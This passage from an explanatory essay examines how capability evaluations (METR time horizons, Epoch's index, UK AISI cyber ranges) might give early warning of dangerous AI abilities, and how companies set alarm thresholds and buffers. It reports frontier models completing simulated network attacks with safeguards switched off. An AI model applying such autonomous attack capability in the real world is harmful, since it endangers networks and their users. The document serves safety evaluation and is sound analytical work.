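where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the task's difficulty. Only the difference between them matters. When they are equal the chance is 50%, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Suppose model A succeeds on a task 80% of the time and model B 50%. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so A's ability is 1.39 above B's. On a harder task where B succeeds 20% of the time, the formula predicts that A will succeed 50% of the time. If A succeeds only 25% of the time, a single scale of ability doesn't describe these two models well. With many models and tasks, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary.

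The running example is a Rasch model with an ability of $\log_2 6$, about 2.6, and a difficulty of $\log_2 40$, about 5.3. METR's method differs from Rasch by replacing the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of human time and giving each AI model its own slope. Because METR fits the models one at a time, a model's horizon doesn't depend on how other models did. A single slope shared by all models later proved better at predicting left-out results. Sharing a slope brings the method closer to Rasch but makes each model's horizon depend slightly on the other models' results.

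### How Epoch combines benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the same idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which developers report scores. Models max out most benchmarks within a few years or even months, and two models often have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method that Epoch uses for its Capabilities Index. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

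$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ a slope that is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three scores or fewer.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. In an invented example, every slope is 1 and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An early model scores 60% on it, so its capability is 0.4. A middle model scores 90%, so its capability is 2.2. The middle model also scores 10% on a new, harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4.4. A late model scores 40% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 4.0. The early model would score about 2% on the new benchmark and the late model about 98% on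 the old one, so neither benchmark alone could measure the distance between them well, but the middle model's scores on both make the measurement possible.

Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The published index rescales these numbers to make them easier to read.

The general index describes what a model can do with a single number, which is an acknowledged simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. This is a limitation for a developer worried about cyberattacks, because a model trained hard on hacking could get much closer to the dangerous level while its general index hardly changed.

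### Graded scores that nobody can extrapolate

A percentage score is graded, but it cannot rise above 100%. Suppose the developer in the running example had tested its models only on 6-hour tasks. The success rates would be 50%, 68%, 82%, 90% and 95% over the five quarterly checks. The gains shrink from 18 points to 5, so a reader would conclude that progress was levelling off, although the length of task the models can handle doubles every four months throughout. Converting the percentages to log-odds makes the trend a straight line, but only while the model still fails some tasks. Once it passes them all, the testers learn only that its ability is beyond what the benchmark can measure.

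Extrapolation therefore needs tasks harder than those the current model can complete. METR's set has no task longer than 30 hours, so METR could not test the example's 40-hour threshold directly. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that models had nearly saturated the set.

A graded scale also needs comparable units, so that a step of a given size represents the same increase in difficulty anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by allowing the relationship between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for AI systems to curve, instead of assuming a straight line. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship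 was close to a straight line.

They see no reason in principle why longer tasks should stay on that line. In the extreme case where all tasks between 10 and 40 hours were equally hard for AI, the developer's model would reach 40 hours as soon as it reached 10, at about month 3, almost eight months before the forecast date. With an eight-month response time, that error would use up all the notice the forecast was meant to give. If difficulty instead rose faster than the line predicts, the model would reach 40 hours later than forecast, which is the safer error. Changing the tasks can also change what the scale measures. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it judged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that it was now estimating a slightly different quantity.

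Finally, the measure must have a stable relation to time, or to some input such as computing power. METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so its method did not build in the steady growth in its chart. But Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four shapes of growth to METR's results and found that they fit equally well. Steady exponential growth put the date when the horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while a curve that bends upwards put it between mid-2028 and early 2032. The shapes should disagree much less about the next ten months than about such a distant target.

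### The objection that these scales do not measure capabilities

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that scales built only from performance data don't measure capabilities. In their view, a capability is a disposition, a stable feature of a system that shows in how it would behave under various conditions, including ones that never arise. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. To measure its fragility, an engineer needs a theory of what makes glass break, a way to measure that cause independently, and a record of how the chance of breaking changes as the cause varies.

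Their AI example is arithmetic. A tester might suppose that difficulty comes from the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The tester can count all three before giving the problem to any AI system. The measurement is a map of how the system's chance of a correct answer changes as the tester varies them.

They compare the usual practice to taking the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat. Somebody dips a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and a few glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with one mark, into the tea. A result is positive if a liquid passes its mark, the chocolate melts or a person flinches. Five positive results out of eight give the tea a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the number depends on which objects were used.

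Item response theory gives a more refined number from the same kind of record, but Voudouris and colleagues think it has the same fault when it isn't backed by a theory of the tasks. Difficulty then means whatever the tested systems failed at, and ability whatever predicts their successes, so each defines the other. Two tasks can have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, and adding a stronger system to the analysis can change the estimated ability of the others. Because nothing ties difficulty to features of the task, nobody can use the scale to write a new task of a chosen difficulty. Voudouris and colleagues don't reject item response theory itself, which psychologists often combine with a theory of why some items are harder, and they grant that data-driven scales are "useful for comparison".

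This criticism applies fully to Epoch's method, which takes both capability and difficulty from the scores, but only partly to METR's. METR sets difficulty by human time before any model attempts the task, and anybody can write a new task of roughly a chosen length. Human time is still a stand-in for how hard a task is for an AI system, and sometimes a bad one. In a small experiment on METR's own software, one task took the code's maintainers under five minutes and an outside contractor an hour and a half, while AI models failed all 30 attempts at it. METR's January note reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

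### Forecasting without a true measure

One possible reply is that a forecaster needs only a number that moves predictably, even if it isn't a true measure. In the tea analogy, someone heating a kettle on a steady flame could dip in the same eight indicators every minute. If two respond after the first minute, three after the second and four after the third, it's reasonable to expect the fifth to respond a minute later, without any theory of heat. Ho and colleagues defend their single number similarly, arguing that it gives informative results that match expert judgement.

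Some evidence supports the reply. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The predictions matched closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The median for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. But they chose the 60% at random, so the older and newer models were mixed across both groups, whereas a forecaster has to predict models newer than any in the data. Any two quantities that both rise year after year will also correlate to some degree.

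An incidental result from Nguyen and Fithian gives stronger support. They plotted the abilities estimated by their own item response model, rescaled to match METR's chart, and the two series were nearly identical ($R^2 = 0.996$). The abilities matched METR's chart more closely than their own improved time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track a general ability quite well even where "time" is the wrong name for it. They caution that the match would not have occurred if the relationship between human time and difficulty had been further from linear.

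The reply doesn't tell the developer where on the scale the danger lies. Ho and colleagues project a capability score of about 4.4 by October 2028, but a person could accept that figure and have no idea what a model with that score could do. They acknowledge the problem and translate scores into time horizons partly to address it. A safety forecast needs to know how difficult the dangerous task is, and if difficulty is estimated only from models' performance, it can't be estimated until some model starts to succeed.

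Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all of 40 attempts, with ability measured in doublings of task length as before. If the task is 4 units above the model, 40 straight failures would happen about 48% of the time. If it is 8 units above, they would happen about 99% of the time. The failures are only about twice as likely at the larger distance, yet in the running example the two distances differ by sixteen months of warning. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, since few models score well on them yet. A forecast based on such an overestimate would put the crossing too late.

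Circular difficulty is therefore a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, and it is worst when every current model is still below the threshold, which is when a warning would be useful. Measuring difficulty independently of AI performance avoids this problem, since people can time a 40-hour task before any model can do it. These task lengths can be wrong, however. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses at task length fall within a factor of four of the true length, and it relies on guesses most for its longest tasks. A fourfold error is two doublings, or eight months at the example's pace. Even an estimate with that much error is better than not knowing whether the task is 4 units away or 8.

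An arbitrary number can also stop tracking the danger without anybody noticing. The kettle forecast fails if somebody changes the flame or swaps the chocolate for butter. Similarly, an AI forecast can fail if a developer trains its models on the kind of task the scale contains. In their textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo treat this as a regular hazard once buyers and regulators start to rely on a benchmark. They also point out that different underlying structures can produce the same pattern of answers, so no amount of data from the benchmark alone can establish what it measures.

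Voudouris and colleagues suggest a way to place a forbidden task on a scale. Testers would find features that harmless and dangerous tasks share, vary them in the harmless ones and extend the resulting curve to the dangerous region, much as engineers estimate the strength of a beam without breaking it. For cyberattacks, the features might be the number of steps in the exploit, the novelty of the flaw and the specialist knowledge required. A developer would then know where the threshold lies on the scale and have safe tasks to run below it. But the method depends on a theory that doesn't yet exist, because researchers don't know which characteristics make cybersecurity tasks hard for AI models.

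## Whether dangerous capabilities rise gradually or in jumps

Even a good graded test with a known dangerous level gives advance warning only if models improve gradually. If one generation of models scored at chance on every relevant task and the next succeeded at the dangerous one, graded scores would stay at the bottom until models had reached the dangerous level, and the test would warn no better than a pass-fail one. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often language models gain abilities this suddenly.

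### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues popularised the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. On this view, performance leaps once a model is large enough to learn a skill, and smaller models' results would not have predicted the leap. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the leaps come from how researchers score the answers.

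Long addition shows how pass-fail scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose the answer has ten digits and a tester gives credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, will get the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 70% per digit the figure is 2.8%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 98% it is 82%.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right in general, a finer score would show the skill rising before the apparent jump, which could serve as a warning. The harm could still jump, even if the jump in skill is an effect of the scoring, because many harms are as all-or-nothing as the ten-digit answer. A break-in that stops halfway, for example, may do little damage. A warning depends on whether a finer score always exists and whether it moves early enough.

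Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found cases where the finer scores did not help much. They trained more than 30 language models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They preferred loss to size because size is a poor guide to ability. For example, LLaMA-13B could outperform GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on a broad set of exam questions called MMLU.

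On eight of the datasets, scores improved smoothly from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems. On these, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. On MMLU, where each question has four options, accuracy stayed at about 25% until that point.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam datasets with continuous measures. The probability a model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the same level. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, started to improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. But a model can lower it while still guessing. A model that puts 25% on the right option and 75% on one wrong option scores 1.125. If it spreads its probabilities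 evenly over all four options, it scores 0.75, though the right option still gets 25%. Du and colleagues make the same general point, that a falling Brier score does not always mean improvement on the task.

Du and colleagues found a point where scores start to rise, but after that point the scores rose gradually. If a capability becomes dangerous only when a model succeeds most of the time, a graded measure would still show it developing before then. There would be much less warning if a model only slightly better than chance were already dangerous.

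The loss also fell smoothly the whole time. A developer that knew the tipping point could watch the loss approach it, which is roughly what OpenAI's proposal to base limits on perplexity would involve. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.2 is a perplexity of about 9. But Du and colleagues located the tipping point using models that had already passed it, and they held the text, the architecture and the way of splitting text into pieces fixed. Nobody can find the tipping point this way for a skill that no model has yet. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict every ability of models with lower loss.

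### Different results from the same training recipe

Chance also makes jumps in capability harder to interpret. A random seed sets a model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees its training data. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much of a jump comes from the size and how much from the seed. To find out, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from hundreds of seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

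In the main experiment, models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, because some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not. With the same training setup, performance could therefore rise smoothly or jump as model size increased, depending on the random seed.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any single piece of the answer. This is evidence against the view that leaps are only an effect of scoring. But the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, except at three layers, the minimum depth at which success was possible. Most runs did not succeed until the models were much larger.

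So the chance that a training run will produce the ability changes smoothly, but a developer that trains one model per generation can't observe that chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 10% for the first generation, 30% for the second, 60% for the third and 90% for the fourth. The probability that the ability first appears in a given generation is then 10% for the first, 27% for the second, 38% for the third and 23% for the fourth. A developer whose first two models lack the ability can't know that the third will probably have it. Training many copies would reveal the trend, but Zhao and colleagues note that this is prohibitively expensive for large models.

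They ran a version that needed less compute on two real language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies of each model, randomly reset the last layers of each copy, and continued training the copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% that guessing would give. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with the 10% mixture.

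The clusters near zero consisted of models that had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The experiment is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, because the models were tiny by current standards and a tester who knew about the format problem could have measured their knowledge another way. But it shows that one missing skill can hide others, as also happens in tests of long tasks.

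Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy on a counting task fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. A lower score from one generation to the next therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress has reversed.

### A chain of 32 steps

Many of the tasks that worry governments are long. An attack on a company's network, for example, can require dozens of steps in a row, and failing any one of them may end the attack. The arithmetic from the ten-digit answer applies here with more steps, and 32 is a useful number to work with because the UK government has tested models on a chain of that length.

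Suppose every step is equally hard, the steps are independent, and the attempt ends at the first failure. If the chance of success at each step is $p$, the chance of completing all 32 is $p^{32}$. The chance of completing at least $k$ steps is $p^k$, and adding these up gives the average number of steps completed:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p\,(1 - p^{32})}{1 - p}.$$

| Success per step | Full completion | Average steps completed | Chance of at least one completion in ten attempts |
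|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 4.0 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 8.7 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 | 99.9% |

Between the first two rows, the step count more than doubles, while a tester who records only full completions will probably still see none. A graded measure can therefore give earlier warning. If the failure rate per step halved every four months, the pace of progress in the running example, the success rate per step would take eight months to rise from 0.80 to 0.95. A developer that began work on its safeguards when the count stood at four steps would finish an eight-month programme just as full completions became common.

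Few developers would start at four steps out of 32, however, and the step count makes the danger look further off than it is. A model that completes 8.7 steps on average has covered about a quarter of the chain, yet an attacker who ran it twenty times would have even odds of at least one full completion. Where attackers can easily try again and lose little when an attempt fails, the test has to trigger a warning while the step count is still low.

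### Results on "The Last Ones"

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

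Indirect evidence suggests that an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged roughly 11 steps. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared commercial models with models that anyone can download. One downloadable model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, about as far along as Opus 4.5.

Each average implies a per-step success rate in the equal-step model, and therefore a rate of full completion to compare with what happened:

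| Model | Released or announced | Average steps | Implied success per step | Implied full completion | Actual full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | 92.2% | 8% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The simple model predicts completions reasonably well. It overestimates them for both of the later AI models, but chance could explain the shortfalls. With a 22% completion rate, ten attempts would all fail about 9% of the time. Harder steps towards the end of the chain would also produce this pattern, because AI models would get a long way and then fail to finish.

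Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, at most about two months after Opus 4.6 reached 16 steps and four to five months after Opus 4.5 reached about 11. If a response takes eight months, work begun with the February model, Opus 4.6, would have finished six months or more after the announcement, and work begun with the November model, Opus 4.5, three to four months after it. These figures assume the most notice possible, because Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it and AISI may not have been able to test each model as soon as it came out.

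The February result could also have been used to forecast the next one. Between November and February the implied failure rate per step fell from 7.8% to 4.7%. Another fall of the same proportion would have brought it to 2.8% in May, which implies 21 steps on average and full completion 40% of the time. AISI recorded 22 steps and 30% in April, a month earlier. The close match is partly luck, since the projection uses two points, one of them inferred, and a formula chosen in hindsight. Still, someone who had the step counts would have had some warning of the April completion.

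OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived in the same month and completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to the technology news site The Decoder. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. In the same tests, that newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With only 10 attempts, one extra success raises the estimated rate by ten percentage points, which is another reason to prefer the step counts.

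### Where real steps depart from the equal-step model

The most important departure is that steps differ in difficulty, and one very hard step can hold up everything after it. Suppose a model attempts a 32-step chain, succeeding at the twelfth step 5% of the time and at every other step 99% of the time. It completes about 11 steps on average and finishes the chain 3.7% of the time. If the next model differs only in succeeding at the twelfth step 80% of the time, it completes 24 steps on average and finishes the chain 59% of the time. The average step count would stay flat until models improved at the twelfth step, then more than double in one generation.

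GLM-5.2 may have met a step like that when it stalled after step 11, but we can't tell from the step counts alone. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the cybersecurity skill for a particular step, or because it can't sustain a long plan. Better planning would probably improve performance gradually across the whole chain, while a single missing skill could appear in the next model.

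Failure at a step is also rarely final, because a model can notice the error and try again until it uses up the tokens (small pieces of text it reads and writes) that testers allow it. If a model succeeds on 80% of tries and gets one try per step, it completes all 32 steps 0.08% of the time. With up to three independent tries per step, it succeeds at each step 99.2% of the time ($1 - 0.2^3$) and completes the chain 77% of the time. Real retries are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. But a model that only got better at recognising its own errors could suddenly look much more dangerous without learning anything new about hacking.

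The number of steps a model completes also depends on its token budget. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens and found that Mythos Preview was still improving as the budget reached that limit. An attacker willing to spend more would presumably get further than AISI's figures indicate. Step counts are therefore comparable only when the budget is the same.

Finally, a model that can complete the range may still be unable to cause a catastrophe. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. If the dangerous level is the ability to attack a defended network, then the first full completion in April was itself an early sign, and how much warning it gave depends on how soon models could handle something harder.

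### A harder range, and no notice

After April, AISI built more difficult ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure for testing. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route to success. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

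On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the simulation in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by the start of September, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

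Some of this leap comes from how the test was run. Mathur adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and again there were no human defenders. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, that access doesn't explain the difference between the models. Eleven successes in eleven runs suggest a true success rate above roughly 75%, so the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was large even allowing for chance.

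Full completions can't show whether the underlying skill jumped or a gradual improvement carried the models over an all-or-nothing line, for the reason the ten-digit sum illustrates. A fall in the failure rate per step from 7% to under 1% would turn a 32-step chain from a very likely failure into a likely success, and with several intermediate models that fall might have looked smooth. There is some evidence of a new ability, though. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models carried out original and experimental security research on their own, which it had not seen models do before. If earlier models failed because they lacked this ability, counting steps in the old range would not have shown it, because that range had a planted route.

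Zero Energy also shows a practical weakness of graded measures. If a designer plants a route, testers can count its steps. Otherwise they have to use coarser signs of progress, such as how much of the network a model reached. Partial credit is thus hardest to define on the tests that most resemble a real attack. AISI had also only just finished the range, so it had no earlier results to show a trend. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that the range "was solved the first time we used it". If a test is first used in the same month that a model crosses the threshold, a graded score gives no more warning than a pass-fail result.

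Once every run succeeds, the success rate can't rise further, but the cost can still fall. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures help in estimating how many attackers could afford to use such a model, but they come too late to warn of the capability itself.

### Which capabilities are likely to give notice

The best candidates for early warning are long tasks with many parts that vary in difficulty and that testers can score separately, where failing one part doesn't block the rest. A model improves at some parts before others, so its average score rises well before it can complete the whole task. Network attacks with a planned route nearly fit this description, but even there, counting completed steps gave between two and five months of warning. More warning would require slower progress or a willingness to act on very low scores.

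Pass-fail tests are less likely to give warning when a dangerous capability depends on one skill that models either have or lack. Possible examples are writing a program that runs on unfamiliar hardware, finding a route that nobody planted, and helping someone with a weapon when the person lacks only one piece of know-how. The experiments on small models suggest two other reasons why tests might give no warning. A model may stay at chance until its training passes a point that nobody could have predicted, or its designers may have been unlucky with earlier runs. Neither experiment involved a dangerous skill or a model near today's frontier, so they show that these things can happen but not how often.

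A rising score is therefore much better evidence than a flat one. Steady gains on the parts of a dangerous task are a good reason to start work on safeguards. A flat score may mean that models are far from completing the task, or that they lack only one skill it requires. A developer that treats a flat score as reassurance makes the same mistake as one that assumes its next model will be cleared because earlier ones were.

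Testers can sometimes tell these two cases apart by recording where each attempt stops. In the equal-step model, the stopping points are scattered along the chain because each step is equally likely to stop a model that reaches it. If most attempts stop at the same step, the average is a poor guide to when a model will complete the whole chain, and testers would learn more by measuring that step on its own.

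## Setting the alarm below the dangerous level

A developer can get advance warning from a pass-fail test by setting the criterion below the dangerous level. If the danger begins at 40-hour tasks, the developer can test the model on much shorter ones and start building safeguards when it succeeds at them. The gap between the alarm level and the dangerous level is the buffer. The result still doesn't show how far the model is from the dangerous level, but it arrives before the model gets there. The warning time depends on the size of the buffer, and a developer that misjudges the size may not find out until too late.

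### Guard bands

Measurement laboratories have long used a similar method. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's reprint of the guide known as JCGM 106, distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value of a property, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. In one of the guide's examples, a litre of industrial waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury, which is the tolerance limit. Because the laboratory's readings contain some error, a sample that reads almost exactly 10 has about an even chance of being over that limit. A cautious laboratory might therefore set its acceptance limit at 9. The range between 9 and 10 is called the guard band.

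The laboratory can accept water that is over the limit, which is called the consumer's risk, or reject water that is within it, which is called the producer's risk. In AI testing, these errors correspond to clearing a dangerous model and raising the alarm on a harmless one. Lowering the acceptance limit reduces the consumer's risk but raises the producer's risk, and only a more accurate measurement reduces both. Laboratories often make the guard band, the gap between the acceptance limit and the real limit, twice the standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a sample that reads exactly at the acceptance limit then has a 2.3% chance of being over the real limit.

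The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. Police who need to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 kilometres an hour, using a radar with a 2% uncertainty, should ticket only drivers measured at 107 or above. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of errors. For a catastrophic capability, clearing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a safe one, so the alarm should be set below the threshold.

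An AI developer's buffer, though, has to cover both measurement error and any capability gains made while safeguards are being built. A guard band for a water sample covers only measurement error, because the sample doesn't gain mercury after the laboratory tests it. But a developer's best model next quarter will probably be stronger than today's, and the safeguards take months to build.

### How large the buffer has to be

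Suppose the developer tests its best model every $I$ months and needs $R$ months to put safeguards in place, and the length of task the model can handle doubles every $D$ months. In the worst case, the model reaches the alarm level the day after a test. The next test comes $I$ months later, and the safeguards are ready $R$ months after that. The climb from the alarm level to the dangerous level must therefore take at least $I + R$ months. In doublings, the buffer is

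$$B = \frac{I + R}{D},$$

and if the danger begins at $H$ hours, the alarm belongs at

$$A = \frac{H}{2^{B}}.$$

With a test every 3 months, a response time of 6 months and a doubling time of 4 months, the buffer is (3 + 6)/4 = 2.25 doublings. If the danger begins at 40 hours, the alarm should be set at about 8.4 hours. The developer in the running example would trip this alarm at month 3, when its model reaches 10.1 hours. It would have safeguards at month 9, almost two months before its model reaches 40 hours. With the eight-month response time used earlier, the buffer grows to 2.75 doublings and the alarm drops to 5.9 hours, just below what the developer's model could already do at month 0.

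The doubling time is the least reliable number in the formula, because the developer has to estimate it from past models and apply it to future ones. The table shows what happens if the developer sets its alarm at 8.4 hours and the true doubling time differs from the estimate.

| True doubling time (months) | Buffer needed (doublings) | Alarm level needed (hours) | Notice from an alarm at 8.4 hours (months) |
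|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.0 | 3.75 to 6.75 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 8.4 | 6 to 9 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.5 to 13.5 |

If the true doubling time is 2 months, the alarm can come as little as 1.5 months before the crossing, and the safeguards arrive 4.5 months late. Even with the luckiest timing, they are late. Errors of this size are plausible, given that METR's forecast for month-long tasks moved by about two and a half years depending on which models it fitted. The developer also can't detect this error from a single pass-fail alarm, since models below 8.4 hours don't trigger it whether time horizons are doubling every two months or every four.

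The buffer must also cover measurement error. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from under 2 hours to over 20, spans about 3.5 doublings. Half of that, 1.75 doublings, is roughly the two standard uncertainties that laboratories use as a guard band. Adding it to the 2.25 doublings for elapsed time gives a buffer of 4 doublings and an alarm at 2.5 hours. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the worst timing and a large measurement error together, but it shows that a careful buffer can put the alarm at the level of models that nobody considers dangerous.

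### Buffers in company policies

Early frameworks set numerical testing schedules. In the first version of its framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic defined a fourfold increase as the improvement the older model would have gained from four times as much training computation.

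An advantage of tying tests to effective compute is that the next test comes sooner if progress speeds up. The part of the buffer that covers the wait between tests therefore stays the same size in doublings. Suppose the developer in the example tests after every 0.75 doublings instead of every 3 months. If the doubling time then falls from 4 months to 2, an alarm at 8.4 hours gives at least 3 months' notice instead of 1.5. That is still too short, because the time needed to respond doesn't shrink with the doubling time.

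The buffer's stated purpose was also narrower than the formula requires. Google DeepMind wrote that its early-warning tests would include a safety buffer "to account for the gap between rounds of evaluation". A buffer that covers only the gap between quarterly tests is 0.75 doublings, which puts the alarm at 23.8 hours. The alarm then comes zero to three months before the crossing. That is enough if the safeguards are ready, but a developer that starts to build them at the alarm will be three to six months late.

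The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, 2026) keeps this purpose but no longer gives a multiple of compute or a number of months in its account of how the company assesses models. Its "alert threshold" flags that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company does that assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and again for later versions whose gains could undermine its earlier case for safety. It says it may test more often or move the alert threshold "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". Making those changes is the right response to an error in the doubling time, but outsiders can't check whether a buffer is adequate in the way they could, in principle, check whether a company had tested at six times the compute.

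Google DeepMind can also raise its alert threshold. When a model sets off the alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level, and may set a new threshold if it judges that the model is still far away. A threshold that was too low should be corrected, but a developer that changes it after a model sets off the alert has a strong incentive to find that the old threshold was too strict. OIML, by contrast, describes a decision rule that people establish before they see the measurement.

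Google DeepMind says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a critical level, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. This lengthens the response time. Version 3.1 of the framework also adds lower "tracked capability levels" for some risks, at which the company applies proportionate safeguards. These shorten the response time if they include some of the safeguards that the critical level requires. In the example, halving the response time from 6 months to 3 would cut the buffer to 1.5 doublings and allow the alarm to be set at 14.1 hours. Google DeepMind has set tracked capability levels for weapons of mass destruction and for automated research and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks.

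Anthropic had a more elaborate schedule in May 2025, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. Staff also had to make informal forecasts of how results would change before the next round. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. For automated research, Anthropic set the alarm below the dangerous level. Its checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting 2 to 8 hours, and it aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that point.

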